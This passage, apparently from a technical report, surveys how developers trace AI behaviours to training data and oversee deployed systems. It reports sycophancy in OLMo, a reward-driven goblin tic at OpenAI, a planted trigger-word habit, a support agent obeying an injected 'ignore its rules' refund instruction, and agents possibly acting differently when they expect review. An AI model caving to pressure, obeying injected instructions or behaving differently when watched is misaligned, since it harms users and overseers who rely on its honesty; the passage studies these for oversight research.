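Exact tracing is much harder with a neural network because each update changes parameters that affect many other situations, whereas an update to a table changes only the value of one action in one situation. A developer therefore can't look for the cause of a network's decision only among experiences of the same junction.

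### A planted habit with a known cause

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026), an independent researcher, tested attribution on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and a habit whose cause was known. Nautiyal taught the model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Supervised fine-tuning on ten examples introduced the association. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of GRPO, about half the rollouts could earn a bonus of 8 for containing "QZXBT". Roughly 1,400 to 1,500 of the 16,000 rollouts earned it, and a good attribution method should identify them. Nautiyal released the test as a set of tools called BehaviorTrace.

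Leave-out retraining showed that the bonus caused part of the habit. Removing the rewarded rollouts cut the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three random seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. With only 20 test prompts, the smallest drop is a change in three answers. On the seed with the largest drop, the model still produced the word 65% of the time because fine-tuning had already taught it.

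Nautiyal did this retraining in an earlier setup, where the bonus continued throughout training. That setup closely resembled the one for the attribution tests, but the retraining runs came before Nautiyal's checks for faults such as a run continuing from an old checkpoint. The results are good evidence that this kind of bonus works, but they don't measure its effect in the runs used to test the attribution methods.

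The methods that used less compute were much worse at identifying the rewarded rollouts. For steps, the table below shows the share of top-ranked rollouts that had earned the bonus. For single rollouts, it shows the probability that a method ranks a rollout with "QZXBT" above one without it from the same group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
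| Steps: best method that looked for the habit | 40% | 39% | 42% |
| Steps: size of gradient only | 42% | 40% | 39% |
| Steps: expected by chance | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Single rollouts: gradient direction | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Single rollouts: size of gradient only | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The 40% result is well above 9%, but ranking steps by the size of their gradients did about as well without using any information about "QZXBT". The bonus made scores differ within groups that would otherwise have produced no training signal, so steps with the bonus tended to have larger gradients. Both approaches found the part of the run where training changed the model. Within that part, no method did noticeably better than chance, because every rollout in a step shared one recorded gradient.

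Nautiyal therefore computed separate gradients for single rollouts. The logs stored only hashes (short codes computed from the text) of the original rollouts, so Nautiyal had to generate new ones from a saved copy of each model. The saved models already produced "QZXBT" in 82% to 93% of rollouts, so a rollout without it was unusual, and ranking rollouts by the probability the model assigned to their text worked at least as well as any gradient method.

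The single-rollout figures in the table are adjusted for this difference in probability. Gradient direction worked on seeds 1 and 2, and gradient size worked on seeds 0 and 2. When Nautiyal drew a new set of rollouts from the seed 1 model, the result for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was not clearly better than guessing. A developer who ran the test once could have reported success or failure depending on which rollouts were drawn.

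Results were more consistent when Nautiyal used only the gradient of the word "QZXBT", which matched the gradient of the habit on all three seeds. Attribution might therefore work better on short passages than on whole rollouts, where the other words obscure the few relevant ones. But a text search for "QZXBT" would find nearly all the rollouts responsible for the habit anyway, and it isn't clear that the approach would work for a habit without such an obvious marker.

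To save space, the software had earlier recorded only the first 65,536 numbers in each gradient. These covered about 43 of the fragments in the model's vocabulary and none of those in the planted words. The program would still have produced a ranking, but it would have contained no information about the habit. Nautiyal fixed the fault by compressing the whole gradient.

### Filtering rollouts by influence

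Attribution scores can improve training even if they can't identify what caused a behaviour. After each round, Hu and colleagues removed rollout steps that seemed likely to make the policy worse, and trained on the rest. Across several games and simulated control tasks, this matched ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. When they trained a language model to write less toxic text, filtering removed about half the data and cut the total running time to about a quarter. Removing data at random made training worse, so the gains didn't come just from using less data.

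In one of the games, Hu and colleagues examined the worst examples and found that many had an advantage with the wrong sign, so training was encouraging a bad move or discouraging a good one. This check also helps with reconstruction, because it identifies places where the logged reward was accurate but training pushed behaviour in the wrong direction.

Liu and colleagues' estimates over several rounds gave larger savings. Their filter needed 43% fewer rollouts on average than ordinary training to reach the same performance.

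In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) applied a similar filter to language models that solve mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning problems. They kept a rollout only if its gradient pointed in roughly the same direction as the gradient from a set of good worked answers. A model with 8 billion parameters answered 68% of school mathematics problems correctly when trained with the filter, compared with 56% when trained with ordinary PPO. The filter was significantly better than the alternatives in 36 of 45 comparisons. Part of the gain may come from the worked answers, which ordinary PPO doesn't use in this way.

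Among rollouts with correct answers, faulty reasoning, such as nonsensical steps or a skipped calculation, was more common in those the filter dropped than in those it kept. A grader that checks only the answer would have rewarded both groups equally.

With a fixed set of examples, a developer can also test the filter's choices by retraining without the examples it removes. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied 200 fine-tuning examples that taught a model when to refuse a request, and flagged those that mainly affected something other than their intended target. Retraining without the flagged examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

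A filter can be wrong about many individual rollouts and still help, provided it removes more harm than good over thousands of them. Tracing one habit to the rollouts that caused it requires being right about the individual rollouts. The filters for reward training also look for rollouts that affect overall performance, which a habit may barely change.

### When the cause is spread across the data

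The habit Nautiyal studied had a concentrated cause by design, but Nautiyal also cites a case where the cause was spread so widely that no small group of examples was responsible. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open language model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked it factual questions and then objected to its correct answers. The model gave in 12% of the time before training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 32% of the time afterwards.

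The training data contained no obvious examples of this. Users corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 pairs, and in those they were usually asking for an update that the model had missed. Preferred answers also weren't more agreeable overall than rejected ones.

Blank and colleagues tried to find the responsible pairs by comparing the model's internal activity before and after training. In earlier work, using this method to filter out 30,000 examples had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, filtering out 60,000 hardly reduced the problem. Training on about 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect, so the developers could have removed over 70% of the data without making the model any less likely to give in.

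Blank and colleagues found the cause by checking which models had written the answers. In about half the preference pairs, a large model had written the preferred answer and a small model from the same family had written the rejected one. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. They trained one copy of OLMo on just these pairs and another on the same pairs with the preferences reversed. The first copy gave in 35% of the time and the second 0.6%.

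This tests causation because only the labels changed, while the prompts and answers stayed the same. It also explains why the search for the examples that caused the behaviour failed. Removing one pair, or even 60,000, left many others with the same slight difference between the two models' answers. The useful question was what would have happened if different models had written the answers.

### The goblins at OpenAI

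OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into a commercial system's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed the two words a few times asked the investigators to check for them as well. In ChatGPT, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

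The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Responses with Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as those without it. The rewards need not have caused this correlation, because Nerdy's instructions told the model to use language playfully and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might produce some mentions of goblins without any special training.

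OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare rollouts from the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins. If the words had no effect on the score, we would expect a figure closer to half.

This is much stronger evidence, because it shows that outputs with the words scored higher. But it only compares existing texts, and those with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways that the reward was meant to encourage. Rescoring the recorded outputs with "goblin" replaced by an ordinary word would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of the playfulness, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. It also doesn't report how much higher the scores were. Even a small difference might have had a large effect, because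 training can rescale scores within each group.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked these mentions in both cases during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. This suggests that the habit spread from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones, which is plausible because the same network produces both. But the two rates could also have risen together if some other reward had favoured goblins everywhere. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have shown which explanation was right.

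OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. This changed the instructions given to an already trained model, so the drop shows that the instructions brought out the habit but doesn't show how the model learned it.

For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. Making both changes at once is a sensible fix, but if the model stops mentioning goblins, nobody will know how much each change contributed. OpenAI's account includes no results from a model trained after these changes, so the investigation has no equivalent of Nautiyal's leave-out retraining. The explanation is probably still right, because the reward favoured the words directly and the habit was strongest where the reward applied.

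The goblin behaviour was also unusually easy to trace. An investigator can count a rare word with a text search, but sycophancy has no single word to search for. Most of the goblin mentions also came from one named setting with its own reward. A reward log with only one total per rollout would not have shown which grader gave goblins higher scores. OpenAI also needed the text of old rollouts, which Nautiyal's logs did not include.

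### How a habit reaches the next model

GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain these words, and the words become more common in later rollouts. Developers then use some of those rollouts as fine-tuning examples, which makes the model even more likely to produce the words. The search shows that the fine-tuning data could have contributed to the increase, but not how much it did, because GPT-5.5 may also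 have trained on the old reward.

Training a new model on an old model's answers can hide a cause from every method that works on a single training run. Suppose a reward raises a habit from 0.1% of the old model's answers to 1%, and the developer fine-tunes the new model on those answers until it also shows the habit in 1% of its answers. Leave-out retraining on the new model's reward log might then correctly show that none of the rewards in that log caused the habit.

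The new model's reward training may also preserve the habit. If its reference model is the fine-tuned version, the penalty for diverging from it discourages any move away from the 1% rate, including a return to 0.1%. To measure the original reward's effect, the developer would have to retrain the old model without that reward, collect new outputs and then train the new model on them.

Filtering the fine-tuning data takes far fewer resources, but it works only on what the filter can recognise. OpenAI found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter for "goblin" would have missed the other four tics. Blank and colleagues' results also suggest that a tendency can pass to a new model through examples that show no sign of it.

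## Estimating what a system would have done

Retraining can show how a different training history would have changed a model. People also ask what a finished model would have done in circumstances that never occurred. In an example from Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, a customer-support agent receives a message that tells it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The shop might then ask about three counterfactuals:

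- A different input: would the agent have paid if the message hadn't contained that instruction?
- A different action at one step: would the shop have kept its money if the agent had asked for approval after looking up the order?
- A different policy in the same world: how much would the shop have paid out last month if a newer model had served the same customers?

Even when only the input changes, we might want to know either how likely the model would be to give the same response or what it would write instead. The method of Liang and colleagues measures only the probability of the same response. If masking some words of the prompt cuts that probability from 50% to 10%, those words supported the response.

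To find out what a system would have done, an experimenter has to let it keep running. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, do this with a simulated robot arm. They restart it from the same position, replace one input (such as a camera image) during one phase of the task, and let every later observation follow from what the robot then does. In 25 of 30 tasks, the input that mattered most changed from one phase to another. The robot sometimes also made up for a lost input and finished the task without returning to its original path, so a change in its movements didn't always change the result.

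### Pearl's three steps

Running a system again with one thing changed shows what tends to happen. It doesn't necessarily show what would have happened on the original occasion. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a three-step procedure for the second question:

1. Use what happened to infer the hidden circumstances (abduction).
2. Change one thing and leave everything else alone (action).
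3. Predict the result under the inferred circumstances (prediction).

Rerunning the system skips the first step and draws new hidden circumstances.

Suppose the support agent approves 60% of a certain kind of request, and would approve 30% under a stricter instruction. Yesterday it approved one. If we run it many times on that request with the stricter instruction, it approves 30% of the time. But suppose it decides by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and approves if the number is below 0.6, or below 0.3 under the stricter instruction. Yesterday's number must have been below 0.6. Half of those numbers are also below 0.3, so there is a 50% chance that the agent would still have approved the request with the same number under the stricter instruction.

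A different program could approve under the stricter instruction when the number is above 0.7. It would also approve 30% of the time, but never with a number that led to approval yesterday, so the chance would be zero. Someone who only measures approval rates couldn't distinguish the two programs. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the general point that two models can behave identically under every intervention and still give different counterfactuals.

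It is hard to estimate what a modified language model would have written because many sampling procedures produce the same word probabilities. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) assume a procedure that adds random noise to each word's score and picks the word with the highest total. They infer which noise could have produced an observed sentence, then reuse it with a modified model. They found that some supposedly narrow modifications, such as one aimed at gender, also changed unrelated text. They justify their choice of noise by its simplicity and long use in models of human choice, and accept that other kinds are possible.

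*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) applies Pearl's steps to the meaning of an action instead of its words. For the support agent, that would mean inferring the circumstances behind the decision to approve, not those behind the exact wording.

A shop deciding whether to adopt the stricter instruction needs only the 30% figure. The harder question matters when someone wants to know whether a rule would have prevented a particular loss. Pearl's medical version asks what fraction of patients who recovered with a treatment would not have recovered without it. No experiment can measure this directly, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. An engineer can copy software to test both conditions, but the copy has to include whatever determined the original result.

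### Weighting the old policy's episodes

Trying a newer model on real customers takes time and might cost the shop money. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how one policy would perform from records of another policy's behaviour. Its basic method, *importance weighting*, gives each logged episode the weight

w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/b(a_T|s_T).

Here b is the policy that produced the log, π is the policy we want to evaluate, and each fraction compares the two policies' probabilities of taking the logged action a in situation s. T is the number of steps. We multiply each episode's total reward by its weight and average the results.

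For example, suppose the old policy chose between A and B by flipping a coin, and that A earned 1 and B earned 0. A new policy that picks A 80% of the time gives A a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and B a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Half the logged episodes contain A, so the weighted average is ½ × 1.6 × 1 + ½ × 0.4 × 0 = 0.8, which is the new policy's true average reward.

The method also works without a model of the environment. An episode's probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the weight. Multiplying an episode's probability under b by its weight therefore gives its probability under π. This makes the estimate *unbiased*, meaning it would be right on average over many logs.

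The estimate from a single log may still be far off. Suppose the old policy flips a coin at each of 20 steps to choose between A and B, and the new policy always picks A. On average, only one logged episode in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, picks A every time. Such an episode gets a weight of 1,048,576, and all others get zero. A log of a million episodes has a 39% chance of containing no such episode, in which case the estimate is zero whatever the new policy would earn.

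Much smaller differences between the policies cause the same problem in longer episodes. If the new policy picks A 60% of the time, each A multiplies the weight by 1.2 and each B by 0.8. The average squared factor is ½ × 1.44 + ½ × 0.64 = 1.04, so over T steps the mean squared weight is 1.04ᵀ. We need roughly that many logged episodes to learn as much as we would from one episode run with the new policy.

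| Steps | Mean squared weight | Weight of an episode with equal numbers of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| 100 | about 50 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | about 10¹⁷ | about 10⁻⁹ |

The average weight is always 1, but in long episodes almost all of that average comes from a few episodes with enormous weights. If the rewards are positive, a log that contains none of these episodes gives an estimate that is far too low, and the estimate may look deceptively steady.

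*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this problem the *curse of horizon*. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proved that, under fairly general conditions, as episodes get longer the weights shrink towards zero and the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially.

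### What the log has to contain

Importance weighting also requires *overlap*, which means the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the old policy never took action C, the log would look the same whether C always succeeds or always fails, no matter how much data we collected from that policy. If the new policy has a 10% chance of picking C at each step, 88% of its 20-step episodes would contain at least one C, and we can't determine from the log how any of those would end without further assumptions.

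A language model usually gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so overlap may hold in theory. But the old model may be so unlikely to write what the new one would that no real log contains an example.

Even with overlap, the estimate can be wrong if the log omits something that influenced both the choice of action and the result, such as whether the server was busy in the earlier example of two tools. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* that such an omission can make a helpful treatment look harmful if doctors prescribe it mainly to the sickest patients.

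The same thing could happen to an AI company that sends difficult tasks to a stronger model. Suppose half its tasks are difficult. Staff send 80% of the difficult tasks and 20% of the easy ones to the stronger model, but nobody records which tasks were difficult.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on difficult tasks | 50% | 30% |
| Success on easy tasks | 100% | 90% |
| Success in the log | 60% | 78% |
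| Success if it had handled every task | 75% | 60% |

The strong model is better at both kinds of task but looks worse in the log. Weighting by the overall share of tasks sent to each model would not correct this. The company would need to know the probability of choosing each model given a task's difficulty, or have data from a period when it assigned tasks at random.

### Remedies and what they cost

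One way to avoid multiplying hundreds of ratios is to compare how often the two policies visit each situation. Liu, Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of states. The old policy usually moves clockwise, and the new one moves anticlockwise just as often. By symmetry, both spend the same share of their time in each state, so the weight for a step is just the ratio for the action at that step. If each policy moves in its usual direction 60% of the time, the mean squared weight is 1.17 however long the episode is. With ordinary weights, it would be about 5 million after 100 steps.

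If the true visit ratios are known and bounded, the variance grows no faster than the square of the episode's length. But researchers have to estimate the ratios, and errors in those estimates bias the result. Using visit ratios can also give higher variance than ordinary weights on short episodes. In a two-step example, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill calculated a variance of 0.32 with exact visit ratios and 0.23 with ordinary weights.

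Weighting by visits helps only if different episodes pass through the same situations. A software agent's situation includes its whole transcript, so it almost never occurs twice. If we treat each transcript as a separate state, the visit ratio is the product of all the earlier action ratios, and the curse of horizon returns. Grouping similar transcripts avoids this, but assumes that the differences we ignore don't matter.

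Another remedy is to learn a model of the environment from the log and run the new policy inside it. This needs no importance weights, but the learned model's errors can build up. If it predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts a whole 100-step episode correctly only 37% of the time. Its predictions are also unreliable when the new policy reaches situations the log doesn't cover, and collecting more of the old policy's episodes may not improve them.

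*Doubly robust* estimators start with a learned prediction and use importance weights to correct its errors. Suppose the log came from coin flips, the new policy always picks A, and a model predicts that A earns 0.7 when it earns 0.8. A has a weight of 2 and makes up half the log, so the estimate is 0.7 + ½ × 2 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.8. The estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are right. It also varies less when the predictions are good, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors.

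*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proves a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate when every history leads to its own state, as in a transcript. Without further knowledge of the environment, even perfect predictions can't remove the variance caused by its randomness.

The remaining remedy is to return to a saved point in an episode and run the new policy from there. This produces evidence about actions that are not in the log, but it requires a saved point, an environment that can continue from it, and a grader able to score the result.

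### Branching an agent's episode

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested how much difference fresh runs make for coding agents. Companies sometimes switch between a large model and a cheaper one partway through a task. A simple way to evaluate such a switch is to combine logged results from each model, which assumes the rest of the episode would have gone the same way.

Gonuguntla instead saved the agent's commands up to 30% or 70% of the way through an episode, repeated them in a fresh copy of the software environment, and let either the same model or the other one continue. The same-model branches were a control, since the agent might have acted differently even without a change of model. The experiment used about 900 runs. The table shows how much the later commands differed from the original ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

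| Switch | Point in the episode | Same model continues | Other model continues | Later steps before the switched run first differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 0.49 | 0.75 | 34% |
| Large to small | 30% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 0.16 | 0.61 | 39% |

After an early switch, therefore, at least 92% of the remaining logged steps were ones the new run never reached in the same way. The log-based predictions were also wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real result was a success. They missed three successes and predicted two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five. The models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own, so these errors are weak evidence about how often log-based predictions fail for better agents. The evidence that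 the models' actions changed is much clearer.

Gonuguntla adds that importance weighting works poorly for these agents because their episodes are long and the two models' texts hardly overlap. Branching avoids both problems and can provide results to check other estimates against.

An investigator can branch an episode to find the step that caused a failure. Shah's method draws a new action at one step, lets the agent continue from there many times, and measures how often the failure still occurs. Asking a language model to find the step by reading the transcript works poorly. On a benchmark Shah cites, the best method of this kind identified the right step about 14% of the time.

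Redrawing one step also redraws every later step, so a change in the outcome may come from one of those instead. Suppose the support agent's decision at step 2 leads to a refund half the time. Redrawing step 2 then prevents the refund half the time, but so does redrawing a harmless choice at step 1, because the agent makes the step 2 decision again. Redrawing step 3, where the agent only calls the refund tool, changes nothing. Shah therefore blames the last step where redrawing has a measurable effect, which here is step 2. The method found the right step in a simulated case with a planted cause. It does not cover real tools with lasting side effects.

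To reduce the number of branches, *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) predicts which events would have large effects if replayed. On unfamiliar kinds of episode, its five highest-ranked events included 93% of the high-effect events. This helps an investigator decide where to branch, but any errors in the replay results used as the standard carry over to the predictions.

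### What a saved state leaves out

In *RippleCP* (2026), which measures the value of saved points in coding agents' work, saving an agent's files and transcript took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring them took 9.7. The saves did not include running programs or open tool sessions, so someone would have to restart any test server that had been running, and it might not return to the same condition.

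In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) examined what even a careful replay can miss by rerunning the recorded code from 71 failed episodes in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A replay passed if it reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the overall test results. With the original settings, 42 episodes passed, and 68 passed when Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before each interaction.

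Most of the difference came from printed text about when login tokens would expire. When only the database and test results were checked, 66 episodes passed with the original settings and 70 with the resets. The expiry text would be harmless in a replay of fixed code, but a live agent might read it and act differently.

Some replays passed every check despite hidden differences. For one episode that had passed under both settings, Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request to each reconstructed copy. Both gave the same reply but stored different data, because their random-number generators had reached different points. In another test, a short program logged out of the current account session and then tried to use the first login token. The token still worked in one copy, where the program added a playlist, but the other copy rejected it.

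These differences arose in a closed simulation. A real agent may also depend on search results or a bank balance that have since changed, and restoring the agent's own state does not restore them. Other agents and people may react to a new action, so their logged replies may no longer apply. If the support agent had asked a customer for proof of purchase, the customer might have sent it, complained or given up, and we can't tell which from the original conversation.

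### Getting the same answer twice

Even a perfectly restored agent may give a different answer to the same prompt. Setting a model's *temperature* to zero makes it always choose the most probable next token, which should remove the randomness. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that the company asked a model the same question 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

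Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and that token affects the rest of the answer.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size (the number of requests a computer processes together). One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Doing the arithmetic with more digits removed the variation on that test and nearly all of it on others.

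Yuan and colleagues mention that these differences can come from the order in which parallel parts of the computation finish. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is not the main cause in ordinary use, because the same batch gives the same result every time. The batch changes with the number of other customers using the server, which changes the order in which the software adds numbers. When the company made the order independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

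The slowdown from making outputs exactly repeatable has since shrunk. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that one request requiring exact repeatability could reduce a whole batch's throughput by 56%. By November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had reported a method that took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into two popular serving programs. Without such a method, changing only the load on the server changed one model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

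Rounding also affects the probabilities needed for importance weighting. Xin and colleagues found that when a training program recomputed the probabilities of its own rollouts, the two values matched exactly for only 1% to 48% of tokens. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made reward training collapse partway through. Training ran smoothly when the company either corrected for the mismatch with importance weights or made the two sets of probabilities identical.

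A developer who runs its own model can therefore easily make new episodes repeatable if it keeps the same hardware, software and settings. A customer who uses the model on a company's servers usually can't control these, and episodes recorded without that control may remain unrepeatable. Exact repetition also doesn't answer Pearl's question by itself. If the prompt changes, reusing the same random numbers gives an answer that depends on how the sampling program turns them into words.

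### What would certify a simulator

For some tasks, a good enough simulator makes all these methods unnecessary. A program that enforces the rules of chess simulates the game exactly. In Gonuguntla's coding tasks, the commands repeated in fresh environments gave the same success or error codes in 99.99% of cases. But a simulator for the support agent would have to include customers, and somebody would have to show that the simulated customers behave like real ones.

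A simulator's agreement with the log is weak evidence that it can estimate what a system would have done. A simulator fitted to the company's log of strong and weak models, which has no record of difficulty, would reproduce the 60% and 78% success rates exactly but recommend the worse model. Agreement with a log also can't show whether the simulator responds correctly to an action that the log never contained.

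A better test would be to use the simulator to predict how a new policy will do, try that policy on randomly chosen customers and compare the results. An accurate prediction would support using the simulator for similar policies and customers, but it would be little evidence that the simulator works for a policy that offers customers something the trial never offered. Checking the simulator's internal state would also help, but Liu and Lu's replays passed several such checks before another request exposed a difference.

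No trial of this kind could show whether the stricter instruction would have stopped yesterday's refund, because a simulator built on either of the two programs in that example would predict every approval rate correctly. To choose between the programs, the shop would need to know how the real agent used its random numbers.

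## Labelling a random share of decisions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed gathering evidence while the system works, rather than working out afterwards what else could have happened, as the methods in the previous section do. Under counterfactual oversight, the system makes its decisions, and a random draw then selects a small share of them for an overseer to judge. Training uses those judgements as labels.

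Labelling a random share of decisions is the strongest reply to the claim that complexity makes counterfactual evaluation infeasible. We can use it only to learn what the overseer would have said about a decision nobody checked, but the number of labels needed doesn't grow with the system.

### Turning the question into a sample

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano imagines a system that flips a biased coin whenever it needs advice. If the coin comes up heads, which happens 0.001% of the time, the system consults a person, who may answer long after the system has had to act. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if it had come up heads and acts as if it had received that advice.

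"What would the overseer have said?" is usually a question about something that never happened. Here it means "What does the overseer say when the coin comes up heads?" The coin sometimes comes up heads, so we can compare the predictions with the overseer's real answers.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also by Christiano, describes making the random draw after each decision. Suppose the support agent from the previous section handles 100,000 requests a month, and a reviewer checks a random 1,000 of its finished decisions and objects to 30. We can estimate that the reviewer would have objected to about 3% of all decisions, or 3,000, give or take about 1,000. The estimate would be equally precise whether the system were a table of senders or a team of agents built on a huge network. It also needs no importance weights, because the sample comes from the current system's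 own decisions.

If the reviewer picks decisions at random after the agent has made them, ignoring everything about the requests, the checked and unchecked decisions can differ only by chance. If the reviewer always checked the first 1,000 requests of the month instead, those customers might differ from later ones, or the agent might learn to take more care at the start of the month.

The method also saves time because the overseer reviews only a small share of decisions. The overseer can spend hours on a decision that the system made in a second, and Christiano suggests that one person could oversee thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day.

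Christiano thinks the idea is close to what engineers already do. They label some data, train a system and release it. If the world changes, or if the system has learned from a coincidence in the data, they label new examples from the system in use. Christiano expects the full version to be overkill in most cases, and would be surprised if anyone needed a cryptographic random-number generator to choose the examples. The idea is worth studying because it might still work for systems far more capable than today's.

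### Four premises

Christiano concludes that a system that behaves well on the labelled decisions must also behave well on the others. For this to make the system safe to use, four things have to be true:

1. Nothing the system knows when it decides helps it predict which decisions the draw will select.
2. The system does well on the labelled decisions, including new kinds as they arrive.
3. The overseer can tell good decisions from bad ones.
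4. People can tolerate the harm from bad decisions that nobody labels.

None of these mentions the number of parameters, graders or training stages, but each can fail.

Developers have the most control over the unpredictability of the draw. Even so, a long task can give the selection away. If a reviewer phones the customer halfway through, the agent may notice and behave differently from then on, so the draw has to wait until the episode ends. (Whether trained systems would behave differently when they expect a label is a matter for the next section.)

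Developers may also prefer to choose which decisions to label. In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, Kumar (2016) reports Christiano's suggestion that people judge the most informative decisions. For example, the first time a phone interrupts a call with a calendar reminder, it could prompt an evaluator to judge whether that was right. This uses the evaluator's time well, but the labels are no longer a representative sample of what the phone does.

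Combining the two can work if every decision keeps a known chance of selection. Suppose 1% of the support agent's 100,000 requests are unusual. Labelling half of those and 0.5% of the rest takes 995 labels, about as many as before. To estimate the overall error rate, the developer counts each labelled unusual request as two and each labelled ordinary one as 200.

Doing well on the labelled decisions is harder when the world changes. Suppose a new kind of request arrives 100 times a month. If the overseer labels 1% of decisions, it will label one of these requests a month. If the agent needs 20 labelled examples to learn the right response, it will take 20 months and handle about 2,000 of these requests by then.

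A system that understands people well may need far fewer examples. Christiano describes someone who says "Please be careful with those boxes". A listener can predict that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping the boxes, without having seen them object to such a plan before. A weaker system has to consult the overseer more often, though many similar systems can share the labels.

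Christiano also proposes a test of whether a system's predictions are good enough to replace quick human decisions. The experimenter records the circumstances of a decision, has people think about it for a long time, and checks whether the system or a hurried person predicted their conclusion more accurately. If the system did, Christiano thinks the case against letting it decide becomes much weaker.

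### A fault in one decision out of 100,000

Labelling a random 1% of decisions is a poor way to find rare faults. If one decision in 100,000 is faulty, the system would make about 100 faulty decisions in every ten million, and the overseer would see only one of them on average.

| Share labelled | Decisions per labelled fault | Labels per labelled fault | Faults per labelled fault |
|---|---|---|---|
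| 100% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 million | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 million | 100,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 10 billion | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The overseer has to judge 100,000 decisions on average to find one fault, whatever share of decisions is labelled. At five minutes each, that takes one person about four years of full-time work. Labelling a larger share only reduces the number of faults that happen before one is found. With 1% labelled, the overseer finds one fault in 100 on average, but there is a 37% chance that the first 100 faults all go unlabelled.

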